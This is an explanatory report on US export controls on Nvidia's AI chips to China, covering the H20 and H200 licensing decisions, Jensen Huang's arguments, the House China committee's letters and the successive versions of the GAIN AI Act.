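# Nvidia and Jensen Huang against the GAIN AI Act and Congress's China hawks

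## US controls on AI chips and Huang's case for selling to China

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing behind modern AI. It held over 80% of the GPU market in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Jensen Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and is its chief executive. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell in China, and Huang has often argued publicly that the restrictions do the United States more harm than good. In 2025 the House China committee, which investigates the Chinese Communist Party's dealings with the United States, pressed Nvidia about its Chinese customers. That year Nvidia also fought the GAIN AI Act, a bill backed by lawmakers from both parties that would make chipmakers offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

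### How an export licence works

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president power over exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. BIS can therefore tighten or loosen a control without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers who object can write letters and hold hearings, but they have to pass another law to bind BIS.

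An export licence is the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled product to a given country or buyer. Officials at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) review the item, its intended use, the reliability of each party and any intelligence on them. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State may also review the application, although the GAO, Congress's audit office, found that poor information-sharing and limited consultation weaken those reviews. In fiscal 2023 BIS handled nearly 38,000 applications, approved 85% and took 38 days on average, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

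Those averages are a poor guide to licensing for AI chips bound for China, because BIS sets a separate review policy for them. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS rejects an application unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, and some trade lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Applicants have a real chance under case-by-case review. The 2018 act also bars the government from charging a fee in connection with a licence application, a provision that became awkward in August 2025.

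The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy of putting commercial technology to military use. BIS gave more specific reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which said that AI models trained on advanced chips can help to design and operate weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. A chip that trains a chatbot can also train a model for weapons design, and BIS has trouble inspecting buyers inside China. BIS therefore controls these chips by performance for the whole country, in addition to blacklisting particular companies.

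### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles this rate because datasheets count each step as two operations. The result is therefore the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

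Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The strictest class of control starts at a TPP of 4,800.

If the rules limited only TPP, sellers could easily get around them by selling smaller chips for buyers to wire together in larger numbers. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuitry in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls into the strictest class if its density reaches 5.92. A lower controlled band begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or at a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5, which puts it in the lower band. If the same computing power were fitted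 onto 600 square millimetres, the density would rise to about 6.7 and the chip would fall into the strictest class.

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip and its memory. Bandwidth matters most for inference, which means running a trained model, because the chip must keep fetching the model's parameters and can easily spend more time waiting for them than calculating. A chip that is slow at arithmetic can therefore pass both tests and still be very good at inference.

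### The H20

The H20 is such a chip, from the second generation that Nvidia modified for China to stay just inside the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the sequence. In October 2022 BIS controlled Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia replaced them in China with the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. (The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.) In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to those chips with the TPP and density limits. The next month Nvidia announced the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer processing cores but fast high-bandwidth memory.

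Nvidia seems to have aimed the H20 just below the lower band of controls, which begins at a TPP of 2,400. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* puts the H100 at 3.3 to 6.69 times the speed of the H20, depending on the number format. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, 15,832, and dividing that by 6.69 implies a TPP of roughly 2,370 for the H20. To keep its density under 3.2 as well, a chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimetres of silicon, so the H20 had to be large for its computing power.

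The design worked for about a year and a half. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20s to China. Nvidia announced an expected charge of about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, then reported an actual charge of $4.5 billion in its May results (Nvidia, 2025). It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the order, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. China had supplied 13% of its revenue in the fiscal year to January, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO downplays China risks ahead of Beijing trip* (2025). In June, Huang said the company would leave China out of its forecasts, according to Rogelberg's *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* (2025).

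In mid-July the administration reversed itself and lifted the ban. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, immediately objected. In August BIS approved sales of the H20 and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, and in return the US government would take 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed to legal difficulties with that arrangement, since the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the 2018 act bans licence fees. Some former officials objected more broadly to trading security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. Beijing raised its own security concerns about the H20, so the licence did not restore Nvidia's old market.

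In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, this time for a 25% cut, which the government collects as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect by allowing case-by-case review of chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second; the H200's bandwidth is 4,800. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and may ship to China no more than half as many chips as it ships for use in the United States. Nine months before the rule, the administration had stopped exports of a chip with a TPP of about 2,370; the H200's is nearly seven times as high.

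### The AI Diffusion Rule

Nvidia's first big fight of 2025 was over a rule aimed mostly at countries other than China. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January, during its last week in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and large chip clusters, and in particular to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. The rule sorted countries into tiers. The United States and 18 partners could buy freely. Most other countries, including Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced licensing and caps on the total computing power they could import. China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial.

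Nvidia attacked the rule in a statement by Ned Finkle, its head of government affairs, who called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Finkle argued that it would restrict technology already common in gaming PCs, "rig market outcomes" and push the world away from American suppliers. Despite its anti-China framing, he said, the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". He contrasted it with the approach of the first Trump administration, which he said had let American companies win on merit. Finkle did not address the problem of third countries, which was the main reason for the rule.

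Huang took a milder line with the new administration. "We need to accelerate the diffusion of American AI technology around the world," he told reporters in Washington on 30 April (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). The administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to start complying. The withdrawal left the older controls on direct sales to China in place, but it gave Nvidia a precedent. When the GAIN AI Act appeared a few months later, the company compared the bill to the withdrawn rule.

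### Huang's argument

Huang made his fullest public case in July 2025, in an interview on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025). He began by saying that "depriving someone of technology is not a goal. It's a tactic." He said the goal is American leadership, which he thinks comes from having the world build on the "American tech stack" (the chips and the software that runs on them), much as world trade runs on the dollar.

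Huang then makes three claims. First, the controls make American companies lose an unusually important market, since by his count half of the world's AI developers are Chinese. Second, the lost sales give Chinese chipmakers an opening. Asked whether the bans had spurred China to build its own industry, Huang compared them to China's recent ban on rare earth exports, which he said had driven American companies to find their own supplies faster than ever before. Third, developers improve the software platform for the chips they use. Chinese companies like Nvidia's chips partly because of CUDA, the platform for programming them, and a developer who has to switch to chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will spend the following years improving Huawei's platform instead.

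Huang made the same argument for the rest of the year. In an October interview quoted by Ma (2025), he warned that what harms China can often harm America too, sometimes more. By December he was asking for more than the return of the H20. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025), he told reporters that he supported export controls in principle and wanted American companies to have "the best and the most and first". But he said Nvidia could no longer sell China weakened chips because "they won't accept that".

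The claim about lost sales is true, as Nvidia's accounts show. The claim that controls push China to build its own chips is harder to assess. China adopted its national semiconductor plan in 2014, well before the AI chip controls, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Beijing tends to shut foreign companies out of a market once Chinese ones can serve it. The controls may well have sped up a policy that they did not cause, but nobody can measure by how much. Huang's statement in April that China was "right behind us" is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Chinese customers had just bought $4.6 billion of a deliberately weakened chip in under a quarter and wanted billions more, which suggests that domestic suppliers could not yet match even that chip, at least in volume.

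Another answer Huang gave on CNN weakens the third claim, about developers. Zakaria asked whether American chips might strengthen the Chinese military. "We don't have to worry about that," Huang replied. He said China's armed forces would not build on American technology, just as the Pentagon would not build on Chinese technology, because Washington could cut off the supply at any time and "they simply can't rely on it." He added that China already had plenty of computing power for military purposes. But the risk of a cut-off should also worry Chinese companies, and the H20 ban had just shown them that it was real. Huang could fairly reply that companies can tolerate a supply risk that an army cannot, but the American stack would still have a weaker hold on Chinese developers than his argument needs.

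Direct evidence also contradicts the claim about the military. In the same month as the interview, the American company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling chip-design software to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. The university is a military institution, and BIS blacklisted it in 2015 for its part in supercomputing linked to nuclear work. The sales of design software prove nothing about Nvidia's chips, but they do show that a Chinese military body relied on American technology for years despite the threat of the kind of cut-off Huang described.

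Huang's critics in Congress, the China hawks, come from both parties and want stricter limits on trade and technology links with China. In the House, Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chairs the China committee, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois was its senior Democrat in 2025. In the Senate, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts is the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. Banks and Warren wrote jointly to Huang in May 2025 about a research centre that Nvidia planned to open in Shanghai. They wrote again in July, when Huang was about to leave for Beijing, two days before the CNN interview aired. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says China's military will avoid U.S. AI tech*, in the second letter they asked him to "refrain from meeting with representatives of any companies" that work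 with the Chinese military.

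## The House China committee's letters on Nvidia's sales

While Banks and Warren were writing to Huang, the House China committee wrote mostly to the Commerce Department. Its one direct approach to Nvidia was in April 2025, when Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi sent the company a letter with questions. Moolenaar alone then signed five letters to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick between July 2025 and January 2026. In them he objected to the sale of two Nvidia chip models to China and proposed a rule that would have allowed some sales.

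### DeepSeek and the request for customer lists

Early in 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at what seemed a fraction of the cost. On 16 April the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report that accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers and copying American models by training on their outputs. The report also said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that needed a licence for export to China.

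The committee used an estimate by the analytics firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. All four types needed a licence by the day the report came out, but the requirement for the H20 was one week old, and a Chinese company could have legally bought A100s until October 2022 and H800s until October 2023 under American rules. So 50,000 of the 60,000 may have been bought legally. The 10,000 H100s, if DeepSeek has them, would be much better evidence of smuggling. 3DTested's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, a second-hand account of a Reuters story, reports Nvidia's claim that DeepSeek lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s.

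The committee suspected that restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. China brought in 25% of Nvidia's revenue in January 2022 and Singapore less than 5%. After the controls the pattern reversed, although chips shipped to Singapore made up less than 2% of revenue. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean minister, had already offered lawmakers an innocent explanation in February, Fortune (2025) reported. He said that Nvidia counted sales by where customers were billed, and that global companies often centralise billing in one hub while the goods go elsewhere. Those goods could still have gone to China, so the billing figures are weak evidence either way. The police investigation is better evidence. Singapore's police reportedly raided 22 locations and arrested at least nine people, and prosecutors charged three. The charge was fraud, though, and the Reuters headline in the committee's endnote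 attributes the link with Nvidia chips to the media.

The committee accused Huang himself of anticipating the 2022 controls and telling his head of GPU engineering to design a chip that would avoid them. Its source is a *Wall Street Journal* profile of the engineer. According to the passage in the endnote, which is less damning than the committee's summary, the engineer cut the performance of Nvidia's top product "to meet the U.S. rules", partly by physically burning parts of the chip. In the press release issued with the report, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the House Select Committee on China instead dates Huang's order to after October 2023, which would make the chip the H20, and calls it "corporate complicity". On either date, Nvidia was designing to the limits that BIS had written. The committee more or less concedes this when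 it objects to American companies supplying "the most advanced chips permissible", which is really an objection to where BIS had set the limits.

In their letter to Huang, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked for information on customers in 11 Asian countries who had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020, as Claims Journal (2025) reported. They also asked for Nvidia's communications with DeepSeek and any contracts with Chinese entities under US restrictions, according to ML Strategies' *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek*, and set a deadline of 30 April. Nvidia answered publicly that it follows "the government's directions to the letter". It gave the committee internal records, which Moolenaar used against the company the following January.

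### The H20 and "the wrong comparison"

The administration lifted the H20 ban in mid-July, and on 18 July Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on China (2025) published. He wrote that most of the discussion compared the H20 with other advanced American chips, and called this "the wrong comparison". He wanted to compare it with chips available in China "at a relevant scale". The controls exist to hold back China's military AI, he argued, so what matters is how much an H20 adds to what a Chinese buyer could get at home.

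Moolenaar's argument from scale is strong. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had estimated in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Moolenaar compared this with the more than 14 million AI chips he expected American companies to deploy that year. The 14 million figure is hard to trace, because his footnote cites a paper on the AI Diffusion framework dated six months before the government issued that rule. An estimate in the committee's April report supports the argument better. It put Nvidia's production for the Chinese market since March 2024 at over 1 million chips, about five times what Kessler thought Huawei could make in a year.

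Moolenaar's claims about quality are less well supported. He wrote that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Huawei could produce. But Wccftech gives Huawei's Ascend 910C a reported speed of 800 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which makes its TPP 800 × 16 = 12,800, more than five times the H20's. The H20's strength is its memory, which Moolenaar did single out, so his claim holds better for running models than for training them. He also wrote that H20s had "directly enabled" R1, citing the April report. That report includes SemiAnalysis's estimate of how many H20s DeepSeek owned, but nothing that connects them to R1.

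One allegation in the letter does concern a breach of the rules. A separate BIS rule bars supplying Chinese supercomputers, and it can cover even chips that pass the performance tests. The Chinese company Tencent had reportedly trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. Drawing on the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Moolenaar argued that this "almost certainly" took a cluster of more than 200 petaflops (200,000 trillion operations per second), which meets the US definition of a supercomputer. At 44 trillion operations per second each, about 4,550 H20s would reach that threshold. The arithmetic is correct, but he inferred the cluster from the model, without direct evidence. Even if Tencent did build such a cluster, that would not show that Nvidia knew about it.

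Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department for a briefing by 8 August on how many H20s would go to China, who would get them, why the policy had changed and how the department would keep the chips from the Chinese military. Neither the department nor Nvidia immediately responded to Reuters. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was meanwhile defending H20 sales as a way to counter Huawei, and BIS approved the sales in August.

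### The rolling technical threshold

The July letter also suggested that BIS set its limits slightly above the level of China's own chips. Moolenaar developed this into a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter of 25 August (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

Each year, intelligence agencies would assess the best AI chip that China could make in commercial quantities. BIS would then set limits on TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth and the speed of links between chips, each a little above that chip's level. Nvidia could sell China chips up to those limits. The limits would rise when Chinese chips improved, regardless of how fast Nvidia's advanced. Moolenaar objected to working down from American technology, for example by selling China America's fourth-best chip.

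He also proposed capping China's total AI computing power, including both domestic and imported chips, at 10% of the American total, because limits on each chip don't restrict the number of chips. If the United States has 100 units of computing power, China is allowed 10. If Chinese factories supply 6, BIS can license 4 units of imports. If they supply 9, it can license only 1, although the imported chips may now be better because the threshold has moved up. If they supply 10 or more, it can license none. China could still exceed the cap with its own chips, since BIS controls only the imports.

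How much Nvidia could have sold under this plan depends on how much AI computing power China already had, which Moolenaar did not say. He wrote in December that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power, which would put the cap at 7.5% of the world total. If China held more than that, the plan would have stopped imports until the American total grew. There may be more room for imports when measured by yearly output. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* quotes an estimate by an analyst, McGuire, that Huawei would produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% as much in 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei. If Nvidia's output stands in for what the United States adds each year, the allowance for imports would grow from 5% of that amount in 2025 to 8% in 2027.

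The letter also proposed letting Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies, up to the same threshold. The cloud companies would verify customers' identities, log their jobs, and exclude military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. American firms would have priority over Chinese firms for chips, which is also the idea behind the GAIN AI Act.

Moolenaar accepted much of Huang's argument and was not asking for a total ban. He too wanted the world to run on an American tech stack, and he wrote that export policy must "continue to ensure China's dependence on U.S. hardware". They disagreed about how to keep Chinese developers. Huang thought Nvidia would lose them to Huawei unless it offered them competitive chips. Moolenaar thought they would have no viable alternative "for the foreseeable future", and pointed to a *Financial Times* report that DeepSeek had tried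 to train its latest model on Huawei chips and failed. If he was right, a slightly better chip would be enough to keep them buying.

But a Chinese company that would gain little from Nvidia's slightly better chips, and fears another cut-off like the H20's, might reasonably choose Huawei's instead. Moolenaar did not put a number on "marginal" either. He wrote only that even "moderately better" chips would undermine American AI companies, and the policy depends on the difference between marginally and moderately better.

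The Commerce Department took a different approach in its January 2026 rule for the H200, which sets fixed ceilings but does not cap China's total. In a June 2026 statement, Moolenaar promoted his own bill, the SCALE Act, which he said would create "a clear export control standard" (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

### Huawei and the H200

By then Moolenaar had already lost the argument over the H200. After Trump announced the sales in December 2025, Bloomberg reported that White House officials had found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of Ascend chips, performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips. The officials also expected Huawei to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Moolenaar disputed both points in a 12 December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

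Moolenaar replied that CloudMatrix gets its performance by using more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system (384 against 72), and that China is short of chips. The research firm TechInsights had found that the 910C's critical components came from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC had made nearly three million chips for a Huawei shell company. With that source closed, Moolenaar doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, "or even at all", and he noted that Huawei's next design, the 910D, was a step backward.

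This is good evidence that Chinese factories were weaker than Huawei's products suggested, but less good evidence that China would soon run short. Each 910C combines two older Ascend chips, so if the three million were of that kind, they would be enough for nearly 1.5 million 910Cs, whether or not the purchase was legal.

The origin of the 910C also matters for Moolenaar's own proposal. In August he had called it China's leading chip in quality and quantity. The H200 exceeds the 910C by 24% in TPP and 50% in memory bandwidth. That is arguably more than marginal, but hardly "generations beyond" China's capabilities, as he now put it. He gets a much larger gap only by not counting the 910C as part of China's domestic production.

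He also warned that China might get "potentially millions" of chips. The Institute for Progress (2026) later estimated that the H200 rule could permit up to one million, which would have about four times the computing power of the AI chips that China could make that year.

Moolenaar asked to see the analysis behind the decision by 15 January. BIS released the H200 rule on 13 January, and he wrote again the next day. His letter (House Select Committee on China, 2026) began by praising the rule's protection of American orders, but he doubted that Nvidia could honestly certify that those orders would not be delayed. The H200 uses a scarce type of memory that Nvidia's best Blackwell chips also need. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s and Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock, so filling the orders would mean making about 1.3 million more.

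### Nvidia's help to DeepSeek

In a letter of 28 January, Moolenaar cited records that Nvidia had given the committee and wrote that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek reach near-frontier performance on H800s, the chips Nvidia had weakened for China (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The records referred to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". According to the records, DeepSeek-V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for its full training. (A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 10,000 H800s would need less than 12 days.) Nvidia had also proposed packaging DeepSeek's model as a ready-made product for its business customers.

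The number of GPU-hours seems to have been public already. *DeepSeek*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of the final training run at $5.576 million, which is exactly $2 for each of 2.788 million hours. CSIS also warns that this leaves out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, so Moolenaar's comparison with what American developers typically need is not fair. It is unclear from the phrase about co-design how much of the work Nvidia did, although the phrase made the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

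Moolenaar did not name any rule that Nvidia had broken. He conceded that DeepSeek had "appeared to be exactly what it claimed: a civilian AI research lab", that it was on no American blacklist and that Nvidia had given it "standard technical support". Sales of the H800 were legal until October 2023, so a violation would have required something else, such as an unlicensed shipment or help to a customer that Nvidia knew to be military. He alleged neither, and he did not say when the engineers had helped DeepSeek. On this evidence, the committee disliked that Nvidia had helped a lawful customer get more out of its chips than officials had hoped when they wrote the controls.

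Later evidence, including Chinese procurement records in an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a research group, indicated that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that military users will not get the chips. Moolenaar's stronger argument was that if Nvidia could not tell where DeepSeek's work would end up, it cannot give that assurance about other Chinese customers. He asked Lutnick for stricter guidance and a briefing by 13 February, and wanted rigorous enforcement even if it "effectively prevents H200 exports to the PRC altogether".

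His new claim that sales to supposedly civilian buyers in China would "inevitably" lead to violations is in tension with his August plan, because the plan's rolling threshold also depends on selling to such buyers. He could answer that the August plan limits the damage by allowing only slightly better chips and capping the total.

Nvidia's reply, reported by AFP in Channels TV's *Nvidia AI Tech ‘Powering China’s Military’*, largely repeated Huang's remark that "we don't have to worry" about the Chinese military using American chips. A spokesperson said that China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that the committee's side was unintentionally helping foreign competitors. "Millions" is hard to reconcile with Kessler's estimate of 200,000 for 2025, or with Chinese orders for two million H200s. The reply also did not address Moolenaar's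 allegation that the military was using a model a civilian company had trained on Nvidia chips, which can happen even if the military never buys a chip from Nvidia.

### Megaspeed

The committee's letters of November 2026 concern possible smuggling, which would be a breach if proven. Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips since June 2024, according to a letter from senators published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The senators cited reports that the Justice Department was investigating Megaspeed for diverting chips to China, and that a Commerce Department inquiry had changed course after Nvidia contacted Commerce officials.

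On 5 November Moolenaar and the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and intelligence committees asked Huang for a closed-door briefing about Megaspeed and Nvidia's protections against espionage, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). They wrote again a week later, this time also to Nvidia's general counsel and Kessler. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026), they called on Congress to add four bills to the annual defence bill, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Huang answered the committee's questions in person on 1 December.

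## What the GAIN AI Act required and why Nvidia opposed it

In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar asked that American companies get AI chips before Chinese companies. The GAIN AI Act would have made this a condition of any licence to sell such chips to China. Its sponsors published several versions between September and November 2025, and Nvidia's best-known objections were to the first version.

### The September amendment

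Banks and Warren first proposed the act as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. Their text, the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would require a licence to send an "advanced integrated circuit", or any product containing one, to most of the world. It exempts only the countries on three BIS lists, which cover most American allies. For sales to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China, and to "countries of concern", a company would also have to certify that American customers came first. This draft defined a country of concern as one that hosts, or plans to host, a military or intelligence facility linked to an embargoed country. BIS would have to deny any application that lacked the required certificate.

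The certificate's first requirement is a right of first refusal for American buyers. Once Nvidia decided to sell chips to a Chinese customer, it would have to publish the price and quantity and wait at least 15 business days. American buyers could ask for all or part of the order on the same terms, and Nvidia would have to give them priority over the Chinese customer. BIS would run an online portal for requests and let small buyers combine theirs to match a large order.

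Nvidia would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one, and that it could not foresee the sale causing a backlog or reducing production capacity for American customers. Finally, it could not give foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans. This condition covers buyers in any foreign country, so a discount on the same chip for a French company could in principle block a sale to China.

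Moolenaar's House companion bill, also called the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), required the same certificate but defined the chips more broadly, to include anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those BIS already controlled.

Both sides misdescribed the reach of the September text. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025), working from a slightly different version, reported that Americans would also get priority over buyers in allied countries, and that the bill would ban exports of chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. In the Banks–Warren text, Americans get first refusal only on chips bound for the embargoed countries and countries hosting their facilities. The 4,800 figure appears in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion that does not bind BIS. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group that campaigned for the bill, told senators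 that it "places no restrictions" on exports to partners and allies, but a partner outside the three lists would have needed a licence.

### What the later bills changed

The Senate passed its defence bill, which included the act, on 9 October. Two weeks later Banks was promoting a new draft. "We've made it stronger in a lot of ways," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) as a standalone bill on 31 October. Banks, Warren and four other senators followed with the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 6 November.

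| | September amendment | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence needed for | Most countries outside three BIS lists | Buyers with a location, headquarters or parent company in a country of concern | Same as the House bill |
| Chips | Any above the thresholds | Data-centre chips only | Data-centre chips only |
| Public notice | Price and quantity | BIS decides the contents | BIS decides, but sellers need not reveal prices, customers, contract terms or delivery dates |
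| Time for US buyers | 15 business days | 15 days to inquire, then 15 business days to act on a request | 15 business days, then another 15 to act on a request |
| Backlog | No definition | Formal requests that the seller cannot fill within standard lead times | Same as the House bill |

"Country of concern" now meant the countries on BIS's embargo lists plus Hong Kong and Macau, about two dozen in all.

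The new bills were much narrower, but Banks had a point about their strength. They classified buyers by ownership as well as location, so a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia would count as a Chinese buyer. They also protected more production capacity. The September version would have required Nvidia to certify only that a sale would not reduce capacity for the chip it was selling. Under the later bills, Nvidia would have had to consider capacity for any covered data-centre chip over the next 12 months, based on what it knew, including what it had told investors.

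Both bills also included an exemption that would help American cloud companies. A "trusted United States person" could send chips to its own data centres abroad, outside the countries of concern, without certain licences that BIS requires. To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half its computing power in the United States and limit ownership from countries of concern to 10%. The Senate bill may cite the wrong section of the export rules for this exemption. It waives licences under section 742.4, but BIS's licensing policy for AI chips is in section 742.6, which the House bill cites.

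### An H20 and a gaming card

Nvidia's H20 passes the GAIN AI Act's first two tests, for TPP and density, because they use the same BIS limits that Nvidia designed the chip to stay under. But the bill adds a third test, which a chip fails if its memory bandwidth is 1,400 gigabytes per second or more. According to Tom's Hardware, the H20 fails this test.

Under the September text, Nvidia publishes the price and quantity and waits three weeks. If a university asks for 200 chips and a start-up for 1,800, they get them on the same terms as the Chinese customer, and 8,000 are left for that customer. Few Americans would probably want a chip that Nvidia had deliberately slowed down, so the right of first refusal would seldom stop a sale.

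The backlog test is a bigger danger to Nvidia, because a single unfilled American request for a "comparable" chip could block all 8,000. Nvidia could argue that the far more powerful H200 is not comparable to an H20, but the Senate bill makes it harder to treat H20s separately from more powerful chips. If H20s and Blackwell chips need the same factory lines, and those lines are full, Nvidia could not honestly certify that making more H20s would not affect American supply. It could more easily certify sales of H20s already in stock.

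The later definition of a backlog helps Nvidia. An order counts as backlogged only if Nvidia cannot fill it within "commercially standard" lead times. Americans for Responsible Innovation cited a report that in late 2024 Blackwell chips were sold out for about 12 months. If a year is the standard wait, an order that has been waiting 11 months is not backlogged. BIS would have had to define the standard in its guidance, and a definition generous to Nvidia could have excluded much of the shortage that the sponsors wanted to fix.

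The two drafts treat gaming cards differently. Reason's *The GAIN AI Act Looks More Like Protectionism Than National Security* (2025) pointed out that existing controls keep Nvidia's RTX 5090 out of China. The September thresholds apply regardless of what a chip is for, so Nvidia would also have needed licences to sell the card, or a PC containing it, in most countries outside the three exempt lists. The November bill excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the card would need no notice or certificate, although the older ban on selling it to China would remain.

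### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia responded within days of the September text, saying that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist" (Malaya Business Insight, 2025). It added that the bill would restrict competition worldwide in any industry that uses "mainstream computing chips", and compared its effects to those of the AI Diffusion Rule. In a separate statement to Tom's Hardware, the company called that rule "self-defeating" and accused pundits of feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply.

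The complaint about mainstream chips was fair, because the September licence requirement covered gaming cards and countries that had nothing to do with China. The later bills fixed both problems. They also resembled the AI Diffusion Rule much less, since they no longer required new licences for most of the world. The requirement that a trusted company keep half its computing power at home still resembles that rule, but only companies that want the exemption would have to meet it.

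The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chipmakers' trade group, told congressional leaders that the September requirements "would be impossible to comply with as a practical matter". The later bills make compliance easier by defining a backlog and limiting what a seller must foresee, but it is still not easy because the seller has to predict its own supply for a year.

Nvidia claimed there was no shortage, an objection that redrafting the bill could not resolve. If the claim was true, Nvidia should have been able to sign the certificate in the later version, with some paperwork and delay. It still opposed the bill in November. It may have worried about the delay, or that BIS would question its forecasts, but if it had enough chips for every American customer, it had much less to fear from the final version than from the first.

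### Was there a shortage?

The bill's sponsors argued that American customers should get chips before Chinese ones. Warren said that American customers should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants", in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*. Banks said the bill simply stopped exports to China while there was "a backlog or demand for those chips" at home, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

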